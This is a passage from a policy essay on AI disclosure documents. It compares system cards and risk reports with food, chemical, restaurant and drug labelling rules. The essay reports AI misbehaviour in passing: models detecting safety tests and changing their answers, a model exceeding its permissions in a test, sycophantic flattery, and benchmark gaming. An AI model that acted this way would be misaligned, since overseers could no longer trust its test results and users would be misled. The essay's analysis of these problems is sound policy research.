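| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. Members of the public who had the card scored higher (2.92) than developers (2.17) and compliance experts (2.31) who had the report, though the groups' tasks differed a little. In this experiment, the specialists gained at least as much from the card as the public did, which weakens the common argument that long reports are fine for specialists because they can cope with them.

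The result calls for some caution, partly because the researchers were scoring the effects of their own card. An email could also score well by repeating the card's list of risks, whether or not the writer understood them. The experiment couldn't test whether the card led people to the right decision, because the systems were invented and participants could take either side. The researchers also paid people to read, so the experiment shows only that a short card helps someone who has already opened it.

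Some participants found the card too thin. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a few preferred the full report because it gave them more to argue with. The card linked to that report, which seems like the obvious solution, since a hospital's purchasing manager could read only the card and a safety researcher could follow the link.

Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed people without technical training longer and shorter versions of an AI model card. People found the longer versions harder to understand. But the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, so a company that wants to look trustworthy has a reason to publish a longer one.

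Regulators and campaign groups have trouble with these documents too. Kawakami and colleagues, as summarised by Bogucka and colleagues, found that the technical details often don't match the decisions these readers have to make, and that the documents don't explain clearly enough what the risks mean in practice. For example, a score on a coding test is little help to a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is safe for schools.

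There is some evidence that people use model cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate positive effect on downloads. Users may have read the new cards and liked what they learned, or they may just have taken a detailed card as a sign that the model was well maintained. Either way, developers who write good cards may gain some users.

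System cards also have a small group of devoted readers. Mowshowitz published his commentary on the November card two days after Anthropic announced the new models. People who would never open a 200-page document can read a commentator's summary, much as home buyers benefit from the community groups that study mortgage data. But these commentators write about what interests them, and much of that is catastrophic risk and the pace of AI research. A parent who wants to know about fever medicine would learn little from it.

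### What the public version left out

A specific, readable document can still leave out something important. Outsiders can rarely detect such omissions because they see only what the company publishes, but in 2026 they had a chance to compare a public document with the private version.

In August, Anthropic published a separate document about catastrophic risks, its *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. The company let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, read an unredacted version and a large amount of internal data.

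The public and private versions differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was also slightly below two, and it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

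The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

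In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording therefore understated how close the company was to that threshold.

The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but a reader would have thought Anthropic was safely below the line when its own staff thought it might have crossed it. A sentence like that could get a company into trouble under the net-impression test that the FDA applies to drug ads.

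METR's larger investigation raised a more serious problem, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) did give the public the main finding the same day.

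Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information that rivals could use to speed up their own research. That is a decent reason, since people who worry about rapid AI progress don't want such information to reach every company. But some of the most important facts about AI risk may therefore never be published, whatever the law requires. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

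A company can also leave something out because the duty to publish begins only when it releases a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. That argument fails once the newer, unreleased models are included. California requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

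Outside review seems to have improved Anthropic's documents. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as its review anticipated. The terms of these reviews have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

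Anthropic also asks its own model for criticism. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Claude called one section of a risk assessment "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had completely redacted an informative incident when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A review by the company's own product cannot replace an independent one, but few companies publish such criticism of themselves.

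Anthropic agreed to this scrutiny voluntarily, and it may look worse than its rivals partly because it let an outsider check. If another company had also softened its private estimate in its public report, probably nobody outside the company would know. A law that required disclosure documents but gave no outsider access to the evidence behind them would reward the companies that reveal least.

### What Anthropic told investors

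Companies work closely with their lawyers on another kind of risk document, the registration statement they must file before selling shares to the American public. It has to describe the main risks of investing in the company. If it contains an important falsehood, or an omission that makes it misleading, investors who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

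Anthropic filed such a statement in early November 2026. Cotra quotes it as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace.

Anthropic used calmer wording for customers. In the system card of 1 September, it rated the risk from automated AI research as low and described the model's effect on the company's research as "in line with current trends". That phrase would be less reassuring to a reader who knew that the trend was close to doubling.

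On 9 November, a day before the amended filing, the company launched its next models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with their achievements, including solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes, and covers safety in a section further down. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of test scores and refers readers to the system card for the methods. The table includes a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects. That is far higher than the other scores listed for the index, but it also means that the work fell short of a human professional's on nearly six in ten projects. A customer has to know how the index works to see this.

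Anthropic may have been franker with investors partly because they could sue, but one company's documents over ten weeks are weak evidence that liability produces candour. Other things changed between September and November. The company's models improved, and METR finished gathering evidence on 29 October, days before the first filing. The documents also differ in scope, since a system card covers whether one model adds to the danger, while a filing covers anything that might hurt the company's shareholders. System cards carry some legal risk too, because SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

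Liability can also make documents worse. A company that fears a lawsuit over an omission will include every risk its lawyers can think of, which is why the risk sections in many American companies' filings grew long and generic. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, tried to fix this by requiring companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under their own heading. If the risk section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

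Legislators could easily apply both rules to system cards. "Output quality varies by language" would move to the back, and the hallucination results on page 122 could move to a two-page summary at the front, about the length Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed for model cards.

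## Does a duty to disclose change what companies sell?

A two-page summary of a system card could be worth requiring even if hardly anyone read it. A company that had to publish an embarrassing figure might improve the model first, which would also benefit users who never saw the document. AI disclosure rules are too new to provide much evidence of this effect, so most of the evidence comes from rules for food, chemicals and restaurants.

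### Food labels and trans fat

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries. Most measured what people bought or ate, and a few measured what manufacturers put in the food.

Food labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%. If a man eats 5 grams of artificial trans fat a day and the amount in everything he buys falls by that percentage, he will eat about 1.8 grams without ever looking at a label. Labels would help him much less with calories, because that benefit goes mainly to people who read them and choose differently.

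The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%. Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) says that many of the 60 studies weren't randomised. It also reports no significant change in the calories, saturated fat or sugar in manufacturers' products, though few studies measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, suggests that companies can change additives more easily than what a food naturally contains.

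Manufacturers also faced pressure from bans. American labels had to show trans fat from January 2006, and substantial reformulation followed, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. But Denmark had already acted against the main source, partially hydrogenated oil, in 2003, and New York City banned it from restaurant food in 2006, according to *A Delphi study for exploring nutritional policy priorities*. A manufacturer that expects more bans has a reason to change its recipes regardless of labelling rules, so labelling probably caused only part of the drop in trans fat.

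Other labels have had smaller effects. *Nutritional Content, Labelling and Marketing of Breakfast Cereals on the Belgian Market* describes a study in Chile, where manufacturers cut nutrients such as sugar by no more than 5% in the run-up to a labelling law. Changes were also small under New Zealand's voluntary star rating, though larger in products that displayed the stars. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* points out that companies in a voluntary scheme can label only their healthier products, or the ones that are easy to reformulate. It suggests that compulsory labels probably change more recipes than voluntary ones, although Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

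### California's cancer warnings

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to harmful amounts of any of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A company that keeps exposure below a "safe harbor" level doesn't have to warn anyone.

Jennifer Ohayon of the nonprofit Silent Spring Institute interviewed 32 business leaders about California's law on toxic chemical warnings. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% of them said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said it had also led to changes in products they sell outside California. Companies said they would rather remove a chemical than put a cancer warning on a product. Some large healthcare institutions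 also encouraged suppliers to use certifiers such as Green Seal, which bars chemicals listed under the law from the cleaning products it approves.

These are the companies' own accounts. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* says the interviews included top-earning brands, which probably have the most to lose from a cancer label. The companies are also anonymous, so outsiders can't check their products.

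Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the effect by tracking 37 chemicals in blood and urine samples that a national health survey collected from Americans between 1999 and 2016. California added 11 of the chemicals to its list during that period, and levels of six fell afterwards. But levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that weren't on the list at the time, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Levels of two parabens, preservatives used in cosmetics, fell although California never listed them. Consumer campaigns had targeted parabens, and Knox and colleagues think such campaigns work especially well when shoppers can find the chemical on an ingredient label.

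Comparing California with other states doesn't settle the question. Levels of the newly listed chemicals changed by about as much in the rest of the country as in California. This would happen if companies reformulated nationwide, as many told Ohayon, but it would also happen if the law did nothing. The strongest evidence that the law had an effect is for DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic. Highly publicised lawsuits followed its listing, and companies settled them by agreeing to reformulate. Silent Spring Institute discloses that the study's funding included payments from Proposition 65 cases.

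The replacements weren't always safer. After California listed BPA, a chemical used in plastic bottles and till receipts, its median level in Americans fell by 15%. Over the same period the level of BPS, a close relative that wasn't on the list, rose by 20%.

Other companies responded to the law by adding warnings without identifying a risk that was likely to need one. In 2016 California allowed a short warning that could consist of little more than the word "Cancer" and a web address. OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), from the state office that runs the scheme, explains that the short version was meant for small packages but ended up on refrigerators, washing machines and stoves. Many businesses used it "prophylactically", to protect themselves from lawsuits. The office asked 40 businesses, most of which used the short warning, about the chemicals in their products.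 Most of the 40 did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning. A pet bed company told a customer who phoned that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but that the company had to put the warning on everything.

California has tightened the rule. Businesses have until 2028 to name at least one chemical in each short warning, according to the law firm BCLP's *Prop. 65 Short-form Warnings Are About to Get Longer*. OEHHA expects that some businesses will discover they don't need a warning when they have to pick a chemical.

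A cancer label is most embarrassing to a company when rival products don't have one. Each unnecessary label makes the necessary ones look more normal, which gives companies less reason to reformulate and shoppers less reason to pay attention.

### The restaurant grades, re-examined

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are probably the most famous success story for disclosure, but part of that story now looks wrong. The evidence that the grades worked comes largely from a 2003 study in which the economists Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell 20% compared with the rest of California. Fung and colleagues based much of their case for disclosure on that study, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades.

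*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and found another explanation for the fall in illness. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, mostly from contaminated eggs, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the grades in 1998. Orange County, which has no restaurant grades, saw its salmonella rate fall by 41% that year, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

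Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. It showed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by roughly a quarter, about the same as it had shown for Los Angeles, although none of the counties there had changed its grading policy.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion because Los Angeles improved a good deal more than central and northern California. They also report that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California isn't significant. The southern counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak, so there is little reason to believe the grades reduced illness.

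Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the study's other findings, that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. Restaurants may well have cleaned their kitchens, but inspectors award the scores, so the fall in illness was the best evidence that higher scores meant safer food.

### When sellers respond

Sellers seem most likely to improve a product when the disclosure is a single measurable quantity, they can reduce it cheaply, a good enough result removes the bad label, and somebody compares their product with others. Trans fat met all four conditions. Manufacturers could switch to other fats, and an American label shows zero if a serving contains less than half a gram. The table compares the cases above with two kinds of chatbot risk.

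| What the seller discloses | One quantity? | Cheap fix? | Can the seller lose the bad label? | Who compares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trans fat | Grams per serving | Other fats | Yes, by getting close to zero | Shoppers, rival brands |
| A chemical on California's list | Amount of exposure | Often, but not always a safer one | Yes, below the safe harbor level | Certifiers, large buyers |
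| Restaurant hygiene | Inspection score | Cleaning | Yes, with an A | Diners |
| Wrong answers about voting | Share of answers | Links to official sites | No | Journalists, nonprofits |
| Flattery by a chatbot | No agreed measure | Unlikely, since users enjoy it | No | Mostly researchers |

The table overstates how similar chatbots are to trans fat. A biscuit maker can lower its laboratory reading only by taking trans fat out of the biscuits. But a chatbot's score covers only the questions in the test, so a company can raise it without improving the answers that most users get.

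### What AI companies have done

Voting is a good test case because the questions have definite answers and mistakes matter. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit had seven chatbots tested. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that 14% of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

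Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, although the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft's response is modest evidence that publishing error rates can change a product, but it isn't evidence for a legal duty to disclose, because outsiders ran the test without one. Measuring how much Copilot improved would also require testing it on new questions.

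Companies sometimes change a product in response to bad publicity, even when no disclosure is required. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users posted examples of its absurd flattery. The company later acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. A duty to publish a sycophancy score would at least have made OpenAI run such a test.

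A company can also improve its score instead of its product. In the same month, Meta entered LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version came second, while the one Meta had released to the public ranked far lower.

People could catch this because they could test the public version themselves. It is harder to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes an audit that checks for this by rewording the questions. When Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated a model, the audit missed a substantial share of the effect. They also warn that a developer could pass the audit by training on reworded questions.

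Another option for companies is to publish less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits of AI companies as inconsistent, with system cards often giving little detail about the auditors' methods. By some analyses, the quality of this reporting has declined. A company can also publish what it knows in vaguer terms, as Anthropic did in the public version of its risk report.

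Like California's short cancer warning, the chatbot notice "can make mistakes" stays in place however much the product improves. A law could instead require a chatbot to display its error rate above every answer about voting unless an independent tester, using new questions, found fewer than 2 errors in 100 answers. A company whose chatbot got 25 in 100 wrong could then remove an embarrassing notice by improving its answers enough to pass.

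A company could also avoid a notice about voting by making its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. That would be fine if the refusal included a link to the official election site. But if companies avoided a similar notice about medicine by making their chatbots refuse every question about doses, a worried father might turn to an internet forum instead. That could replace one risk with a similar one, as could happen when BPS replaces BPA.

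### When disclosure makes the adviser worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may then give more biased advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons in later experiments. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they say, or because they feel entitled to after being open about the conflict.

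Some researchers study the effects of disclosure with jars of coins. In an example with invented figures, a jar holds $20 and an adviser earns more if the client overestimates the amount. The adviser suggests $24, and the client, who doesn't know about the payment, guesses $23. If the adviser has to disclose the payment, he suggests $30 instead, and the client subtracts $5 and guesses $25. Although she is more sceptical, her guess is now $5 too high instead of $3.

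Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* uses coin jars to study advisers who have a reputation to protect. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies compete, but competition protects users only if they find out which chatbot misled them. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a side effect may never learn that it was wrong.

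The perverse effect isn't certain either. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, say that laboratory experiments have had mixed results, and that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harm in some of them. But they think the experiments in which disclosure works best are unrealistic, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

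Nobody seems to have tested whether AI disclaimers have this effect on companies. Studies of these disclaimers, such as Todkar's, measure how readers respond. But the employees who write a company's ads or decide how much testing to do could feel that the small disclaimer under the text box relieves them of moral responsibility.

If New York revives its accuracy notice, researchers could test whether a duty to disclose changes what companies sell. Grok's warning would have to move from the terms of service to the screen, where ChatGPT already has one. Researchers could compare the two chatbots' answers and advertising for six months before and after the change. If Grok's answers got worse relative to ChatGPT's, or its ads made bolder claims, that would be a reason to worry. Evidence from one company would be weak, so it would help if legislators made several companies comply on different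 dates.

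## Can an AI system's risks be stated the way a drug's can?

New York's accuracy notice would be easy to write because it contains no facts about any particular chatbot. A drug-style risk statement would be much harder because a chatbot's maker has no approved label to copy, and it isn't clear that anyone could write such a label.

### A pill and a chatbot

The label of Migralto, the invented migraine pill, may change if doctors report new side effects, but its ingredients stay the same. By contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model, in September 2026 and a successor about eleven weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company can also change a chatbot without replacing the model. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently changed Claude's default instructions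 to improve its responses to requests for voting advice.

A drug also has an approved use, such as treating migraine in adults. The examples on OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* include finding a pediatrician, hunting for an apartment, choosing low-carb snacks and filling in a tax form. Under drug rules, each of these would be a separate use with its own evidence. People will also use the model in ways the company never advertised, such as asking whether to leave a husband.

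The evidence about risks is different too. In a drug trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo, then compare what happens to the two groups. AI companies mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark can measure how often a model gives wrong answers about medicines, but not how many people take the wrong dose as a result. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would make fewer mistakes with a search engine.

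Researchers can run trials of chatbots with a comparison group. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues that Blanchard and colleagues describe, the models did well on their own, but the people who used them did not get similarly good results. A company with only the benchmark result could have advertised it as a success.

A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, who can weigh them against the benefits, whereas a chatbot's mistakes often harm someone other than the user. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how much notice he must give, gets a wrong answer, and tells his tenant to leave a month too early. The tenant didn't choose the chatbot and may never have seen an ad for it. Warning the landlord protects her only if he cares enough to check the answer. Some drugs also harm people who don't take them. Overuse of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that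 infect other people, and a list of side effects does little to prevent this.

Chatbot users have no prescribing doctor to explain the risks, so they probably won't learn about any that the product's ads and interface leave out.

### A thirty-second ad under drug-style rules

Suppose drug-style rules applied to Wrenly, an invented general chatbot, and its maker bought a 30-second television ad. At 150 words a minute, the narrator would have time for 75 words. The table gives a full script, with X and Y as blanks the company would have to fill.

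| Part of the ad | What the narrator reads | Can available data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim | "Need a dentist, a cheaper apartment or an answer at midnight? Ask Wrenly. It searches, books and fills in the forms." | Partly. Companies have demonstrations and benchmark scores, but few trials of whether users end up better off. |
| Main risk: false answers | "Wrenly can be wrong and sound sure. Out of 100 everyday questions, it gets X wrong." | Yes for the first sentence. No for X. |
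| Main risk: flattery | "It may take your side when you are wrong." | Yes, as a warning. There is no agreed way to measure how often. |
| What not to use it for | "Do not rely on it alone for medicine doses or voting deadlines." | Partly. Tests have found errors about voting, but there is no approved list of unsafe uses. |
| Who should not use it | "Do not use it for company if you are Y." | No. |
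| Where to read more | "Full test results are on Wrenly's website." | Yes, but only for what the company chose to test. |

The risks take up about 19 of the 30 seconds, and the script still leaves out private data and persuasion. Wrenly's maker would have to choose which risks to name and would have an obvious reason to choose the least embarrassing ones.

The benefit claim would also be hard to support. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks. That is decent evidence that a model can fill in forms, but to show that Wrenly helps people find cheaper apartments, its maker would need something like a trial comparing the rents found by people who searched with Wrenly and people who searched without it. Such a trial is possible, but it would cover only one of Wrenly's uses.

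Superlatives would be even harder to support. The FDA objected to an untested claim of superiority in the Wegovy ad. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It has benchmark scores to compare, but there is no generally accepted test for which model is most aligned.

The hardest part of the warning to write is who should not use the product. Migralto's narrator can tell people who have had a stroke not to take the pill because the approved label identifies them. The French trial found that personal conversations with chatbots left people lonelier on average, but that result doesn't show which people should avoid them. Wrenly's maker could warn people who are "already lonely" or "under 16", but either warning would be a guess. California's mandatory warning about companion chatbots avoids guessing by mentioning only "some minors", without specifying which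 ones.

The script has no equivalent of "ask your doctor" either. It sends viewers to a website, which few of them are likely to visit.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

To fill in X, Wrenly's maker might look for a published hallucination rate. The firm Artificial Analysis tests leading models on factual questions about many topics. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A television viewer who heard "59%" would probably conclude, wrongly, that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false.

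The rate measures how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not get right.

If GPT-6.2 Astra answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives a false answer to 59% of the other 30, or about 18 (0.59 × 30 = 17.7). On the remaining 12, it refuses or admits that it doesn't know. The 59% rate would therefore mean about 18 false answers per 100 questions. The assumption of 70 correct answers is reasonable because the best accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, on an earlier version of the test, was 67%.

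A much better or much worse model could have the same 59% rate. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right would give only about six false answers, while one that got 20 right would give about 47.

The table does the same arithmetic for two Google models, whose accuracy Artificial Analysis has published.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Share of answers given that are wrong |
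|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (assuming 70 right) | 70 | 18 | 12 | 59% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Argon makes very few false statements but leaves half of the questions unanswered. On these figures, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 22 more questions correctly than Argon and 16 more incorrectly. Someone settling a bet about an old film might prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, while a father asking about fever medicine would be much better off with Argon. They could not both choose well from a single number on a label.

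If the law made companies publish only the hallucination rate, they could lower it by making their chatbots refuse more often. A chatbot that declined every question would score 0%. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it is a very small model that few people would choose for its general knowledge.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives Argon 46 (48 minus 2). This score is harder to game by refusing to answer, but it isn't a good measure of danger because a right answer about a film can cancel out a wrong one about a medicine.

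Companies can also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. At 2:23 p.m. on launch day, the post gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and its predecessor's as 12.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which lowered the new model's rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI kept changing the figures after that. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance".

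In October, Artificial Analysis put the hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at 50%. The gap between 2% and 50% is too large for both figures to measure the same thing, so both could be accurate. But if a law required companies to disclose "the hallucination rate" without defining it, OpenAI could choose the 2%. Requiring companies to disclose such a disputable figure might also be hard to defend in court, where a compelled statement is easier to defend if it is "factual and uncontroversial".

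### A figure closer to ordinary use

Wrenly's ad is about everyday questions, and the chatbot tests before the November midterms come closer to those. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven chatbots, word for word. This test produced the 14% error rate that McQue reported for October's answers on how to vote.

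Gardner, who founded the nonprofit behind the test, also reports that only 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. More than half of the faulty answers were therefore unlikely to cause anyone to lose their vote. A warning about voting should use the 5.9% figure because it separates serious errors from minor ones, as a drug ad should distinguish a heart attack from nausea.

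An average can hide big differences between users. When researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A label with one overall figure would be least accurate for the people the chatbot serves worst.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, not the web version. The nonprofit compared the two internally and said the results were similar, but outsiders cannot check this. A drug company would have trouble making this objection, because the tablets in a trial are normally the same as those sold in pharmacies.

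NPR's reporters also ran their own test, asking five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, in which the reporters often claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT", Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September.

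The companies have a point, because a user's risk depends on both how often a situation arises and how badly the chatbot handles it. But only the companies can count their users' conversations. A small percentage can also be many people. If Wrenly had 50 million conversations a week, 0.01% would be 5,000 requests for voting advice.

Other tests of chatbots on elections have produced different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), published in September, describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't happening this year.

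So for questions about elections alone, X could be 6, 14, about 30 or 48. The figures differ partly because one test counted incomplete answers as failures and another didn't, and because writing a full voter guide is harder than giving the date of an election. Before requiring companies to publish X, a regulator would have to decide which questions to ask, what counts as wrong and who marks the answers.

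### Why test results may not describe ordinary use

Even a well-defined test measures a model only under particular settings. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% at maximum effort, which lets the model reason the most before it answers. Someone asking a quick question in an app may be using a lower setting, with a different error rate.

Updates make the figures outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index, but its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for the older model at the same effort setting. By late November, an ad filmed in September with the older figure would have understated the new model's rate. This is a good reason to put the numbers on the product's screen, where the company can change them the same day and show which version they describe, rather than in television ads.

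A harder problem is that some models can recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often do this, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or odd responses from simulated software can reveal the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

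An AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a pill can't do. Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but an AI model can do this without anyone programming it to. Patients in a drug trial may also behave differently because they know they are in one, but researchers can deal with that by giving a comparison group a placebo.

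Test awareness probably affects some figures much more than others. Recognising a quiz doesn't supply a missing fact such as Michigan's registration deadline, so a model can't easily fake a high score on voting questions, although it might guess less often than usual. Figures for how a model behaves are a bigger worry. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That could be a real improvement, but if the newer model was also better at recognising the test, some of the gain might disappear in ordinary use.

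A regulator could require any company that publishes a figure like 0% to publish how often the model showed signs of recognising the test. It could also ask for error rates from a random sample of real conversations, which would avoid the problem of artificial tests. Those conversations would need strong privacy protections, since some would include letters from people's doctors.

### Products with a stated use

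Many of these problems arise because a general chatbot has no specific intended use. A product that does one thing for a known group of people is much easier to test. The nearest working example is the FDA's approach to medical devices that use AI.

A company that makes software to look for signs of a stroke in brain scans must tell the FDA what the software is for and get the agency's permission before selling it. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA recommends that the labelling explain how the device uses AI, what information goes in and what result comes out. The labelling should also describe the intended users, the device's known limitations and its performance in testing, including for different groups of patients where appropriate. The FDA suggests a model card as one way to present this information.

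FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, even in its final form. But the agency reviews the evidence and labelling before the device goes on sale, so its maker has more reason to follow the guidance than a chatbot maker has to fill in a voluntary model card.

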